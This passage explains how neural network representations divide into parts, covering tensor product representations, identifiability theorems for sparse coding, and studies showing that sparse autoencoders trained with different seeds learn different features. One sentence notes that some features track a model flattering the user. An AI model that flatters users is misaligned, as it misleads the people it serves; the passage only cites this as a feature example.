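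One remedy is to give every combination its own direction, such as one for cats as the subject and another for cats as the object. This requires a very large number of directions. In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith calculate the equivalent number for LISA, a model of human reasoning that gives each combination its own group of neurons. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, LISA needs 16 million groups for the nouns in their roles and 32 billion more for simple propositions like "dogs chase cats". The human brain has about 100 billion neurons. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models store each combination of word and position separately, for a similar reason.

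Smolensky's solution is the tensor product representation, or TPR. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product of two vectors, written ⊗, is the list of all products of a number from the first and a number from the second, so (2, 3) ⊗ (1, 5) is (2, 10, 3, 15). The vector for the whole structure is the sum of the products:

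s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

A tensor product representation encodes "Cats chase dogs" as the sum cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object. Exchanging the nouns gives a different sum, although the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" stay the same. McCoy and colleagues also allow the representation to be W(s) + b, where s is the sum, W is a matrix and b is an offset, because stretching, rotating or shifting the whole space need not change its structure.

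The letter pairs are a small TPR. The fillers are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the role of first letter is (1, 0), and the role of second letter is (0, 1). CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1).

Recovering a filler is called unbinding, and it uses a separate vector u for each role. Multiplying u by its role vector number by number and adding up the results gives 1, while doing the same with any other role vector gives 0. Suppose the role vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (4, 1). Unbinding with the first role vector gives 4, which is C's 3 plus A's 1. The correct unbinding vector for the first role is (1, −1), which gives 4 − 1 = 3, the value of C. Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is always possible if each role has at most one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

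This theorem guarantees that someone who already knows the roles can recover the fillers, but it does not determine which roles are the right ones. For example, the vector (4, 2) is a TPR with the letters 3 and 1 as fillers in the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1), and also a TPR with 4 and 2 as fillers in the roles of sum (1, 0) and difference (0, 1). Both sets of roles are linearly independent, so unbinding is exact for both.

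Even someone who is sure the fillers are letters has to choose the roles. Smolensky describes the string "ab" either as "a" in the role of first letter and "b" in the role of second letter, or as a single filler, "a", in the role "immediately before b". The choice matters when a network stores several strings in one vector. With positional roles, the sum of "ab" and "cd" equals the sum of "ad" and "cb". With neighbour roles the two sums differ, but roles based on the letters on each side cannot distinguish "aaa" from "aaaa". The better scheme also depends on the task. The past tense of a regular English verb depends on its last sound, as in "weeded" and "buzzed", not on how many sounds come before it, so neighbour roles suit a network that has to learn past tenses.

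### What could favour one reading

Four kinds of evidence can favour one reading of (4, 2) over the other, although none of them comes from the vector itself.

The first is how the parts combine across inputs. Any of the three letters can appear in either position, which gives all nine pairs. The sums range from 2 to 6 and the differences from −2 to 2, which would allow 25 combinations, but only nine occur. For example, a sum of 6 with a difference of 2 would need a fourth letter. Letters therefore describe the set of vectors the network produces better than sums and differences do. This depends on the inputs, and for other inputs sums and differences could be the better description.

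The second is what later layers do with the vector. FM stereo stations transmit the sum of the left and right channels and, separately, their difference. A mono radio uses only the sum, while a stereo radio uses both signals to recover the two channels. Similarly, a neuron that receives only the second number of (4, 2) and sets negative inputs to zero would be active for CA and inactive for AC and BB. It would indicate whether the letters are out of alphabetical order, and an explanation of it would have to mention the difference. A later layer that prints the letters has to compute half the sum and half the difference of the two numbers, which supports treating the letters as constituents.

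Smolensky identifies a limit to this kind of evidence. If every step in a network is linear, so that each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of others, then versions of the network that use different coordinates behave identically, with a few qualifications. Only nonlinear steps, such as setting negative values to zero, can make one set of coordinates matter to the output. One qualification is that damage can affect the versions differently. Silencing the first neuron turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which loses the C and keeps the A, but it turns (4, 2) into (0, 2), which ruins both letters and keeps the difference.

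The third is whether the network can use a part in a position where that part never appeared during training. Phillips tested this with pairs drawn from five objects, one of which never came second during training. In an ordinary feedforward network with separate input and output neurons for each position, examples with "Mary" in first place don't train the weights for "Mary" in second place, so Phillips concluded that there is no reason to expect such a network to succeed. A recurrent network receives the objects one at a time through the same weights. After training on 200 pairs, it handled the missing object perfectly in second place in all five runs. After 50 pairs, it averaged 76%. The recurrent network can be said to represent "Mary" independently of position, while the feedforward network represents "Mary first" and "Mary second" separately. McCoy and colleagues report a similar kind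 of generalization in language models.

This test can also distinguish a decomposition into letters from one into sums and differences. Suppose C never comes second during training. The new pair AC then puts a familiar letter in a new position, whereas its difference, −2, has never occurred. If a nonlinear network handles AC correctly, that is some evidence for the decomposition into letters. It isn't conclusive, because a network that had learned a smooth rule for differences might extend it by one step.

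The fourth is whether several parts are versions of one. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network that encodes an ordered pair as x + Ay, where A is a fixed matrix that marks the second position. An SAE trained on such vectors would probably find two directions for each concept, v and Av, and they call these duplicates "echo" features. A flat list of latents would then contain "cats first" and "cats second" as unrelated entries, with no entry for cats. If researchers found one matrix that turned many of the latents into their duplicates, they would have good evidence that the shared concept is the real building block. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a conjecture about idealized networks.

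Different kinds of evidence may support different sets of parts. A network might reverse the letters in one layer by changing the sign of the difference and name them in the next. The network would then use both sets of parts, and neither would be privileged, so the vector would have only components. If every kind of evidence supports the same set, it seems reasonable to call its members constituents, in a sense that depends on this network and its inputs.

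Dummett meant something different by "components", namely patterns that a thought shares with others, such as "( ) killed himself". The sum of 4 is a pattern of this kind, since CA, AC and BB share it. But a predicate is only one pattern in a thought, while the sum and the difference together determine the whole vector. Dummett could also say that we must grasp the constituents before we can notice the pattern, but a network may compute the sum without ever having computed the letters.

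### Vehicle and content

Some of these disagreements come from confusing a representation's vehicle with its content, which philosophers of mind distinguish. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as ink on paper or a vector of activations, and the content is what it represents. A library call number can stand for a book with twelve chapters without having chapters itself. Fodor and McLaughlin similarly objected that Smolensky's vectors had structured content but no structure of their own.

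A vector can be decomposed in several ways even when the content it represents can be decomposed in only one. The string CA consists only of a C followed by an A. But the vector that represents it, (4, 2), is equally (3, 3) + (1, −1), the contributions of the two letters, and (4, 0) + (0, 2), the contributions of the sum and the difference. So a researcher may be right that the vector represents CA but wrong that the network builds it from letters.

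A representation can also divide in only one way while its content divides in several. "Hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide" divides into words in only one way, but Frege held that the thought it expresses can be divided in several ways. Similarly, 24 has a unique prime factorization, 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, but this determines what 24 stands for only for someone who knows the code. In a code that writes one digit for each letter, 24 would stand for BD.

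A proof that a vector has a unique decomposition is a proof about the representational vehicle. To support a claim about what the network represents, it needs a further argument that the parts of the vector carry the parts of the content. In SAE research, researchers usually make this argument by inspection. After the SAE divides the vector, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate each latent and labels the latent.

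### Are word meanings made of features?

Grindrod examines this step for the meanings of words. He begins with holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. The vectors inside language models seem to support it, because words with similar meanings lie close together and a single number in a vector usually means nothing by itself. SAEs suggest a rival account, which he calls the feature composition view. On that view, the meaning of "king" might be a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. A model that reads about a toy lion might start from the usual vector for "lion", remove the feature "dangerous" and add "cuddly".

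An SAE rebuilds a vector by adding up features, but this does not show that the features are parts of the content the vector carries, so it does not establish the rival account. Grindrod makes the point with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many strips would be alike, and the same strip would help to rebuild many different words. But the strips would reflect the font and the layout, and nobody would take them for parts of the words' meanings.

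The argument is sound, but many SAE features respond to something people can name, whereas a strip means nothing. Grindrod accepts that this difference counts in favour of the feature composition view, so he turns to whether meanings have parts at all.

Fodor once defended definitional parts but later rejected them. He pointed out that philosophers have found hardly any successful definitions beyond a few words such as "bachelor" and "vixen", and that there is little evidence that children learn basic meanings first and then assemble complex ones. He also drew on W. V. O. Quine's argument that nobody has given a non-circular account of which statements are true by definition. Grindrod thinks SAEs give defenders of definitional parts a reply. Older theories assumed that a basic meaning either is or is not part of a word's meaning, whereas a feature can contribute to any degree. This difference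 might explain why definitions kept failing. Features that emerge from huge amounts of text are also a new kind of evidence, although defenders would still have to explain why studies of children haven't found them.

Fodor's "residuum problem" is harder to answer. If the meaning of "red" contains the meaning "coloured", then taking "coloured" away should leave another possible meaning, whatever distinguishes red from the other colours. But anything that picks out red things already picks out coloured things. So either the remainder is not a possible meaning, or it was sufficient for "red" by itself and "coloured" was redundant. Degrees make the problem worse, because it is unclear what "king" would mean with half as much "royal". Grindrod leaves the problem open. The problem concerns content, however. Subtracting one vector from another always gives a vector, but the result may not mean anything.

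Grindrod's main case against the feature composition view rests on examples of actual features. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael speaks of "growing grim about the mouth". Only four features of an SAE trained on a very small language model were noticeably active on the word "growing". The strongest, at about 45% of its maximum, responded to forms of "grow". The others, at 15% or less, responded to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and apparently to verbs about parts of the body. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually tidy. The four features do describe the word's role in the sentence, but the first covers nearly the whole meaning of "grow", which leaves little for the others to contribute.

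Features from a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, looked no more basic. A random sample included features for references to air conditioning systems, terms for sports injuries and a keyword from computer code. Other features track grammar or the model's own behaviour, such as flattering the user. Making the dictionary larger does not help. Large dictionaries can have tens of millions of entries, far more than a language has words, and training for sparsity then rewards very specific features over general ones. Grindrod concludes that SAE features are not the basic parts of word meanings. He proposes keeping holism by treating them as further units alongside words, each with its own neighbours.

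Grindrod's argument shows that the features SAEs now find are poor candidates for constituents of meaning. It is compatible with holism but gives it little new support, because Grindrod himself calls sparsity an imperfect proxy for meaning, and a method that divides meanings badly is weak evidence that they have no good division.

Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism has its own uniqueness problem, because a word can have different neighbours in two sets of vectors. Grindrod and his co-authors reply that meaning lies in the pattern of neighbours, which different spaces can represent more or less well. Spaces with different coordinates, or even different numbers of dimensions, can therefore capture the same meanings. On this view, the change from (3, 1) to (4, 2) is harmless because it multiplies every distance between letter pairs by the same factor, about 1.4. A holist doesn't have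 to decide whether the letters or the sum and difference are the real parts. But the slanted roles (1, 0) and (1, 1) do change the neighbours. CA is closer to AA than to AC in the original coordinates, but equally close to both with the slanted roles.

Grindrod adds the condition that a pattern of neighbours needs separate items to connect. But a feature is a direction, and there is always another direction between any two, so if every direction counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many. He replies that nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning, so the space of meanings must be at least partly discrete. This is plausible for that pair, but it rests on intuition about meanings, not on any measurement of the network.

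## When does mathematics guarantee a single decomposition?

We can write the linear account of a representation as y = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and z lists the amounts. Researchers call z the code. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, point out that this equation never has a unique solution when A and z are both unknown. For any invertible matrix M,

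y = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z)

so the dictionary AM with the code M⁻¹z gives the same vector. In the two-neuron example, a matrix of this kind turns the letters into their sum and difference. More inputs don't help, because the same M works for all of them.

A decomposition can therefore be identifiable only under assumptions that exclude every M except those that reorder or rescale the directions. Whether an assumption is strong enough to do this is a mathematical question, separate from whether the assumption is true of a given network.

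### Independence

Independent component analysis is a signal-processing method for separating mixtures, such as recordings of several people talking at once. It treats each recording as a weighted sum of the sources and assumes the sources vary independently. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that, under these assumptions, the recordings determine the sources, except for their order and scale, if there are at least as many recordings as sources and at most one source has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

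The letter pairs show why independence helps. If all nine pairs are equally common, the first letter carries no information about the second. The sum and the difference carry information about each other, since a sum of 6 occurs only with a difference of 0, while a sum of 4 also occurs with differences of 2 and −2. Requiring independence therefore selects the letters over their sum and difference. This fails for Gaussian amounts. If two independent Gaussian amounts have the same spread, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so their sum and difference are independent too.

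Independence guarantees much less without the assumption that the data is a weighted sum of the sources. In the 2010s many researchers hoped that neural networks would learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with separate numbers for factors such as an object's colour, size and position. Comon's theorem does not cover this case because pixels are not a weighted sum of such factors. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone is then never enough to identify the factors. Their construction stretches each factor until it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotates the result and undoes the stretching. The new factors are mixtures of the old ones, but they are just as independent and have the same distribution. A model built on them produces the same images equally often, so no method that sees only the images can tell which factors are the original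 ones. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues connect the trouble with SAEs to this general impossibility, but the theorem covers models that can mix their factors in any way. An SAE's decoder can only add up directions, and only a few at a time, so the theorem does not settle the matter for SAEs.

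### One code for a known dictionary

Sparsity can make a decomposition unique even when there are more directions than dimensions, a case Comon's theorem doesn't cover. Proofs about sparsity address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a known dictionary allows only one sparse code for each vector, whether the data allow only one dictionary, and whether an SAE finds that code or dictionary.

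Even if we know the dictionary, every vector has infinitely many codes when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions. The five directions of the pentagon, for example, add up to zero, so we can raise all five amounts equally without changing the vector. Sparsity excludes most of these codes. Whether it leaves only one depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced the spark.

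If every code uses at most k directions, a spark greater than 2k guarantees that no two codes give the same vector. Suppose two different codes gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would produce a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Those directions would be linearly dependent, so the spark would be at most 2k. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) puts the result in a form that is useful for checking an answer. If a code has fewer active directions than half the spark, it is the sparsest possible, so there is no need to search through every combination of directions to be sure.

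Take a space of three dimensions with the direction e₁ = (1, 0, 0) for "blue", e₂ = (0, 1, 0) for "square", e₃ = (0, 0, 1) for some unrelated feature, and d₄ = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 for "blue square". The vector (1, 1, 0) has two obvious codes:

| Code | Active directions | Sum of amounts |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂ | 2 | 2 |
| √2 × d₄ | 1 | 1.41 |

No two of the four directions are parallel, but e₁, e₂ and d₄ are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active direction are therefore unique, since 3 > 2, but codes with two are not guaranteed to be, since 3 < 4. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) equals both e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ + 0.71d₄.

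√2 × d₄ is the sparsest code for (1, 1, 0) by Bruckstein and colleagues' criterion, because it uses one direction and one is less than half of three. It is still the sparsest code even if the network produced the vector by adding "blue" to "square". The theorem guarantees that the sparsest code is the network's code only if the network's code meets the criterion, and a code with two active directions does not.

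The same thing happens in Leask and colleagues' larger example, which has three colours and three shapes. If each colour and each shape has its own perpendicular direction of length one, a dictionary of those six directions uses two active directions per figure, with amounts that add up to 2. A dictionary of nine, with one direction for each combination of colour and shape, uses one active direction per figure, with an amount of 1.41. The dictionary of nine has the lower penalty whether the penalty counts the active directions or adds up their amounts.

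The six perpendicular directions are linearly independent, so their codes are always unique. The nine combinations have a spark of 4, because "blue square" plus "red triangle" equals "blue triangle" plus "red square". If the network represents a picture of two figures by adding their vectors, a picture of a blue square and a red triangle has two codes in the dictionary of nine, one of which is wrong. It has only one code in the dictionary of six, but that code does not solve the binding problem, because it does not indicate which colour goes with which shape.

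### Allowing for noise

The spark indicates only whether two codes give exactly the same vector. If two directions are a tenth of a degree apart, codes that differ only in which of the two they use give different vectors, but a tiny error is enough to confuse them. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that deals with this. A dictionary D has the property at order s, with constant δ, if

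(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s active directions. In words, the squared length of the vector must stay close to the squared length of the code. To guarantee unique codes with k active directions, the property has to hold at order 2k with δ below 1, because the difference between two such codes can have 2k active directions. A nonzero difference then always gives a nonzero vector, and a smaller δ leaves more room for error.

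In the blue-square dictionary, δ is 0.71 at order 2, so codes with one active direction are unique and stable under small errors. At order 3, δ reaches 1, because the nonzero code e₁ + e₂ − √2 × d₄ produces the zero vector.

Both conditions are usually impractical to check, because one would have to examine every set of 2k directions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A quicker test uses the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. The spark is always at least 1 + 1/μ. In the blue-square dictionary μ is 0.71, so the spark is at least 2.4. Since it must be a whole number, it is at least 3, which is its actual value. For larger dictionaries this bound is too loose. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about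 0.033, so the test can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active directions, while SAEs of that size typically use 40.

Random dictionaries allow unique decompositions with far more active features than the coherence test can guarantee. If we draw the directions at random, the spark takes its largest possible value, one more than the number of dimensions. The restricted isometry property also holds with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(m/k), where k is the number of active features and m is the number of directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that about 920 dimensions are enough to recover 100 active features out of a million, while recovering the amounts with a single linear step would take about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear methods but not for linear ones. These figures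 are encouraging if the feature directions of real networks resemble random ones, but related concepts tend to have similar directions, and those are the concepts a researcher most needs to tell apart.

### One dictionary for the data

An SAE has to find the dictionary as well as the codes. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the same spark condition is also enough to recover both if the data are varied enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data exactly, with at most k active directions per vector, must then match the original up to order and scale.

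The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with two active directions. All mixtures of "blue" and "square" lie in one plane. Another dictionary has only finitely many pairs of directions, so with enough mixtures, one of its pairs must produce two mixtures that point in different directions, and that pair must span the same plane. The same argument applies to mixtures of "blue" and "triangle", which lie in a second plane. The two planes meet only in the line through "blue", and a dictionary that accounts for all such planes must include that line.

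The data need two kinds of variety. The amounts have to vary, because if "blue" and "square" always occur in equal amounts, their mixtures form a line and do not determine a plane. The partners also have to vary, because if "blue" occurs only with "square", there is no second plane to intersect with the first. In the coloured shapes, the partners vary but the amounts do not, which is why the dictionary of nine combinations can compete with the dictionary of six. If the data also included some pale blue squares and some faintly drawn ones, the nine combinations would no longer rebuild the data.

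In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the theorem to noisy data by showing that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the dictionary. They also showed that not every combination of directions has to occur, and calculated that 144 figures with suitably varied amounts, 16 for each pairing of colour and shape, are enough to identify the six directions. The theorem also covers dictionaries that are too large, but the guarantee weakens quickly. A rival dictionary with seven entries must contain at least four of the six true directions. With eight entries the guarantee falls to two, and with nine to none. This matters for SAEs because researchers choose the size of the dictionary without knowing how many features there are.

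Even when data determine a unique dictionary, one vector can have several codes. In Garfinkle and Hillar's example, the dictionary has five perpendicular directions, e₁ to e₅, and a sixth, v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. The six directions are arranged in a circle, and the data contain only mixtures of neighbouring pairs. These mixtures determine the dictionary, but v − e₅, a mixture of two neighbours, also equals e₁ + e₃.

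These theorems assume an enormous amount of data. Hillar and Sommer's main result uses k times the square of the number of possible combinations. For six directions with two active at a time, this is 450 vectors. For a dictionary of 4,096 entries with 40 active, it is more than 10¹⁹⁰. Garfinkle and Hillar need far fewer distinct combinations, as few as one per direction, but their proof still uses an astronomical number of examples of each. These amounts are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar list the amount actually needed as an open problem.

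### Whether an SAE finds the answer

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies Hillar and Sommer's theorem to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent activations. Song and colleagues argue that two such SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, under three conditions: every code has exactly k active latents, the reconstruction error is zero on data as varied as the theorem requires, and the encoder has a "round-trip" property, meaning that it returns any sparse code when given the vector built from that code. They prove that the round-trip property implies the spark condition.

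The architecture ensures the first condition, and training pushes the SAE towards zero error. But zero error does not imply the round-trip property. An SAE with the blue-square dictionary could encode (1, 1, 0) as √2 × d₄ and rebuild it perfectly, even though we built the vector from the code e₁ + e₂. So the argument describes what an ideal TopK SAE would do, but gives little reason to expect the same of a real one.

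The encoder's simplicity also limits what an SAE can recover. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. If their amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE that minimizes reconstruction error returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. This is not entirely due to the SAE, because the amounts 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector and are sparser, so no method could recover the original amounts from the vector alone.

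Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE has only one best solution, up to the order of its latents, when features are extremely sparse, and that this solution recovers the features exactly. Extremely sparse means that almost no input contains more than one feature. The theorem also assumes that the SAE has as many latents as there are features, and that no two feature directions point even partly the same way. The encoder measures how far the input vector points along each direction. When one feature is active, the encoder gets the right amount for that feature and zero or a negative number for every other, and the next step sets the negative numbers to zero. When two features are active, the measurements interfere. Typical SAEs have dozens of latents active at once, so this theorem does not explain why they work.

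To test whether an SAE's errors come from its encoder or its dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated data from a known dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a slower procedure that searches for a sparse code for each vector separately. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the true amounts almost perfectly, with an average correlation of at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 features. With the SAE's dictionary, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. A classical method that alternates between improving the codes and the dictionary worked well for a few hundred features, but its average correlation fell to about 0.3 at 10,000.

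A decomposition can be recoverable in principle even when the usual training methods fail to find it. The encoder may matter more in other settings. Nelson and colleagues found on their own synthetic data that a good dictionary was not enough without an encoder that worked in several steps.

### Four conditions for near-uniqueness

The theorems of Nelson and colleagues concern two SAEs trained separately on the same data. One shows that a stable dictionary does not imply stable codes. The proof constructs a dictionary containing e₁, e₂ and two tilted directions in the same plane, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) is then both e₁ + e₂ and 0.75 times the sum of the tilted directions. Each pair can rebuild every vector in the plane, so two encoders can share this dictionary, have the same error and the same number of active latents, and never activate the same set of latents.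 The theorem proves that such dictionaries exist, but not that trained SAEs learn them.

Their positive theorem gives four conditions under which two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes, up to order and sign:

- Both SAEs rebuild every vector with a small enough error.
- For each combination of latents that occurs, the amounts vary in every direction that the combination allows.
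- Each latent occurs in two combinations that have no other latent in common, and any two latents also occur in combinations that don't overlap.
- If we pool the latents of any two combinations that occur, they satisfy the restricted isometry property with δ below 1.

The formal version also assumes that the vectors have a maximum length and that the amounts are the best possible for the active latents. The proof extends the argument about intersecting planes. When the error is low, each combination in one SAE must match a combination in the other that spans almost the same space. The overlaps between combinations then determine which individual latents match. The disagreement between the SAEs shrinks to zero as the error does.

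The condition on pooled latents is the main advance because it covers only combinations that occur in the data, not every possible set, which makes it feasible to measure. This restriction also means that the guarantee holds only for the input distribution the SAEs were trained on. Nelson and colleagues state that meeting the condition does not show that an SAE has found the true features.

The second condition was originally too weak. The team found a gap in the proof after a conference had accepted the paper, while translating the proofs into the proof-checking language Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The condition guaranteed enough varied examples of each combination in one SAE, but the proof also required those same examples to share a combination in the other SAE. A stronger condition on how the amounts vary closes the gap without changing the conclusion.

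The theorem is much less informative about SAEs of realistic size. The error it allows depends on a constant that measures how varied the amounts are, and in the repaired proof this constant shrinks extremely fast as dictionaries grow. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, the size Nelson and colleagues trained, the proof requires an error smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ times the length of the longest code it allows. No computer stores activations that precisely. A better proof might allow a much larger error, but for now the theorem describes what happens as the error approaches zero and does not guarantee a single decomposition for any SAE that people use.

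### When nobody knows how many features there are

Two SAEs can learn matching features because both have the same wrong size. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing dictionaries with any number of entries. It treats two dictionaries as equivalent if one only splits the other's features more finely, for example by replacing "dog" with "small dog" and "large dog", so that a combination of the pieces gives back the original direction. Its theorem guarantees uniqueness only for the smallest set of features.

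One result assumes that amounts are never negative, that each vector contains only a few features, that a feature's amount is not negligible when it is present, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. It also assumes that any two features rarely occur together. Among the vectors that contain one feature, the share that also contain another must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. Under these conditions, averaging the vectors that contain a feature roughly recovers its direction, because the other features in those vectors vary too much to affect the average significantly. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features that an SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the threshold of 1/16.

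A larger version of the coloured shapes example shows how this theorem selects an answer. Suppose there are 100 colours and 100 shapes, all perpendicular and all combined equally often. Each colour occurs with a given shape 1% of the time, well below the threshold of about 7%, so the 200 colours and shapes meet the conditions. The 10,000 combinations do not meet them, because "blue square" and "blue triangle" are 60° apart, too close to count as nearly perpendicular. The combinations also do not count as a finer splitting, because "blue square" would have to be a piece of both "blue" and "square", and the definition assigns each piece to only one feature.

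The theorem therefore selects the 200 directions, even though the 10,000 still have a lower sparsity penalty. Most people would want this answer, but it comes from the assumption about angles, and the data would fit either description. Someone who thinks a network might have a "blue square" feature 60° from its "blue triangle" feature has no reason to accept that assumption.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

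The spark condition is the easiest to defend. Garfinkle and Hillar show that almost every dictionary satisfies it if the space has at least 2k dimensions, and 768 dimensions is far more than the 80 needed for 40 active latents. However, training does not choose directions at random. Nelson and colleagues note that TopK dictionaries often contain two nearly opposite directions, because standard SAEs do not allow negative amounts. Two exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, which lowers the spark to 2, so the theorem does not apply even with one active direction. Nearly opposite directions satisfy the spark condition but push δ close to 1.

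Researchers have measured the approximate restricted isometry property in real models, but only on average, whereas the theorem needs a limit on the worst case. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Nelson and colleagues report an average squared deviation of 0.18 for a standard TopK SAE and 0.11 for one trained to reduce it. Among 80 directions, a single combination that cancelled out completely would add only about 0.0125 to the average, so a dictionary with either figure could still have exact ambiguities.

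Small error and extreme sparsity clearly fail, given how much SAE reconstructions lose and how many latents are active at once.

The conditions on which features occur together probably also fail for at least some features. If a model has one feature for dogs and another for animals, and "animal" is active whenever "dog" is, then any two combinations that share "dog" also share "animal". This violates both Nelson and colleagues' third condition and Chen and colleagues' limit on co-occurrence, which is about 1.6% for a dictionary of 4,096 features. A training method that favours sparsity could merge "animal" into "dog", and the theorems don't rule this out.

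Researchers also don't know whether the features a network uses are sparse, or how many there are. So on language models, unlike on synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues can test only whether the codes are useful for tasks such as classifying text. But researchers can train several SAEs on the same model and compare what they learn.

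## Do sparse autoencoders recover one set of parts?

A random seed sets the starting values of an SAE's encoder and decoder, which training then adjusts. If the data allowed only one good dictionary and training always reached it, changing the seed would change only the order of the latents.

### Same data, different seeds

Comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents, since entry 17 of one dictionary has no special connection to entry 17 of the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once for the decoder directions, which determine what a latent adds to the rebuilt vector, and once for the encoder directions, which determine when it activates.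 They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, which is much closer than chance would produce, since unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%. The similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of latents with a close partner and one of "orphans" whose assigned partner was mostly unrelated.

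Training more SAEs finds counterparts for some of the orphans, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero. Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement by the many local optima in the training problem (solutions that no small adjustment can improve), with different starting points leading to different optima.

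Some orphan latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to stray characters inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but this example shows that one SAE can miss a feature that another SAE of the same size finds in the same data.

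Agreement improved with longer training and fell as researchers added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once. The effect of size is evidence against the idea that larger SAEs will converge on the true list of features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested many more seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a match, meaning a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% (roughly 8,500) had a match in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% (roughly 1,600) had one in at most 5%. More training shrank this unstable group only up to a point, and it still made up about 8% of latents after ten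 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### What counts as the same latent

Both 30% and 75% are estimates of the chance that a latent in one SAE has a counterpart in another, but the two studies differed in almost every other way. The Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents, and in Paulo and Belrose's tests, agreement fell as SAEs got larger. The Llama SAEs also decomposed the output of a feedforward network, one of the blocks inside a layer, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues decomposed the residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the SAEs' decoders.

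The matching rule alone can greatly change the share of latents that have a counterpart. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both kinds of rule to the same SAEs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. Under a decoder-only rule, 48% of the latents had a counterpart, compared with 1.7% under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. The gap between 30% and 75% therefore can't be read as a difference between Llama and GPT-2.

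Which of the two rules is appropriate depends on how the latents are used. Steering a model by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's vectors mainly requires that direction to be reproducible, while detecting a concept requires the latent to activate on the same inputs in every run, which depends on the encoder.

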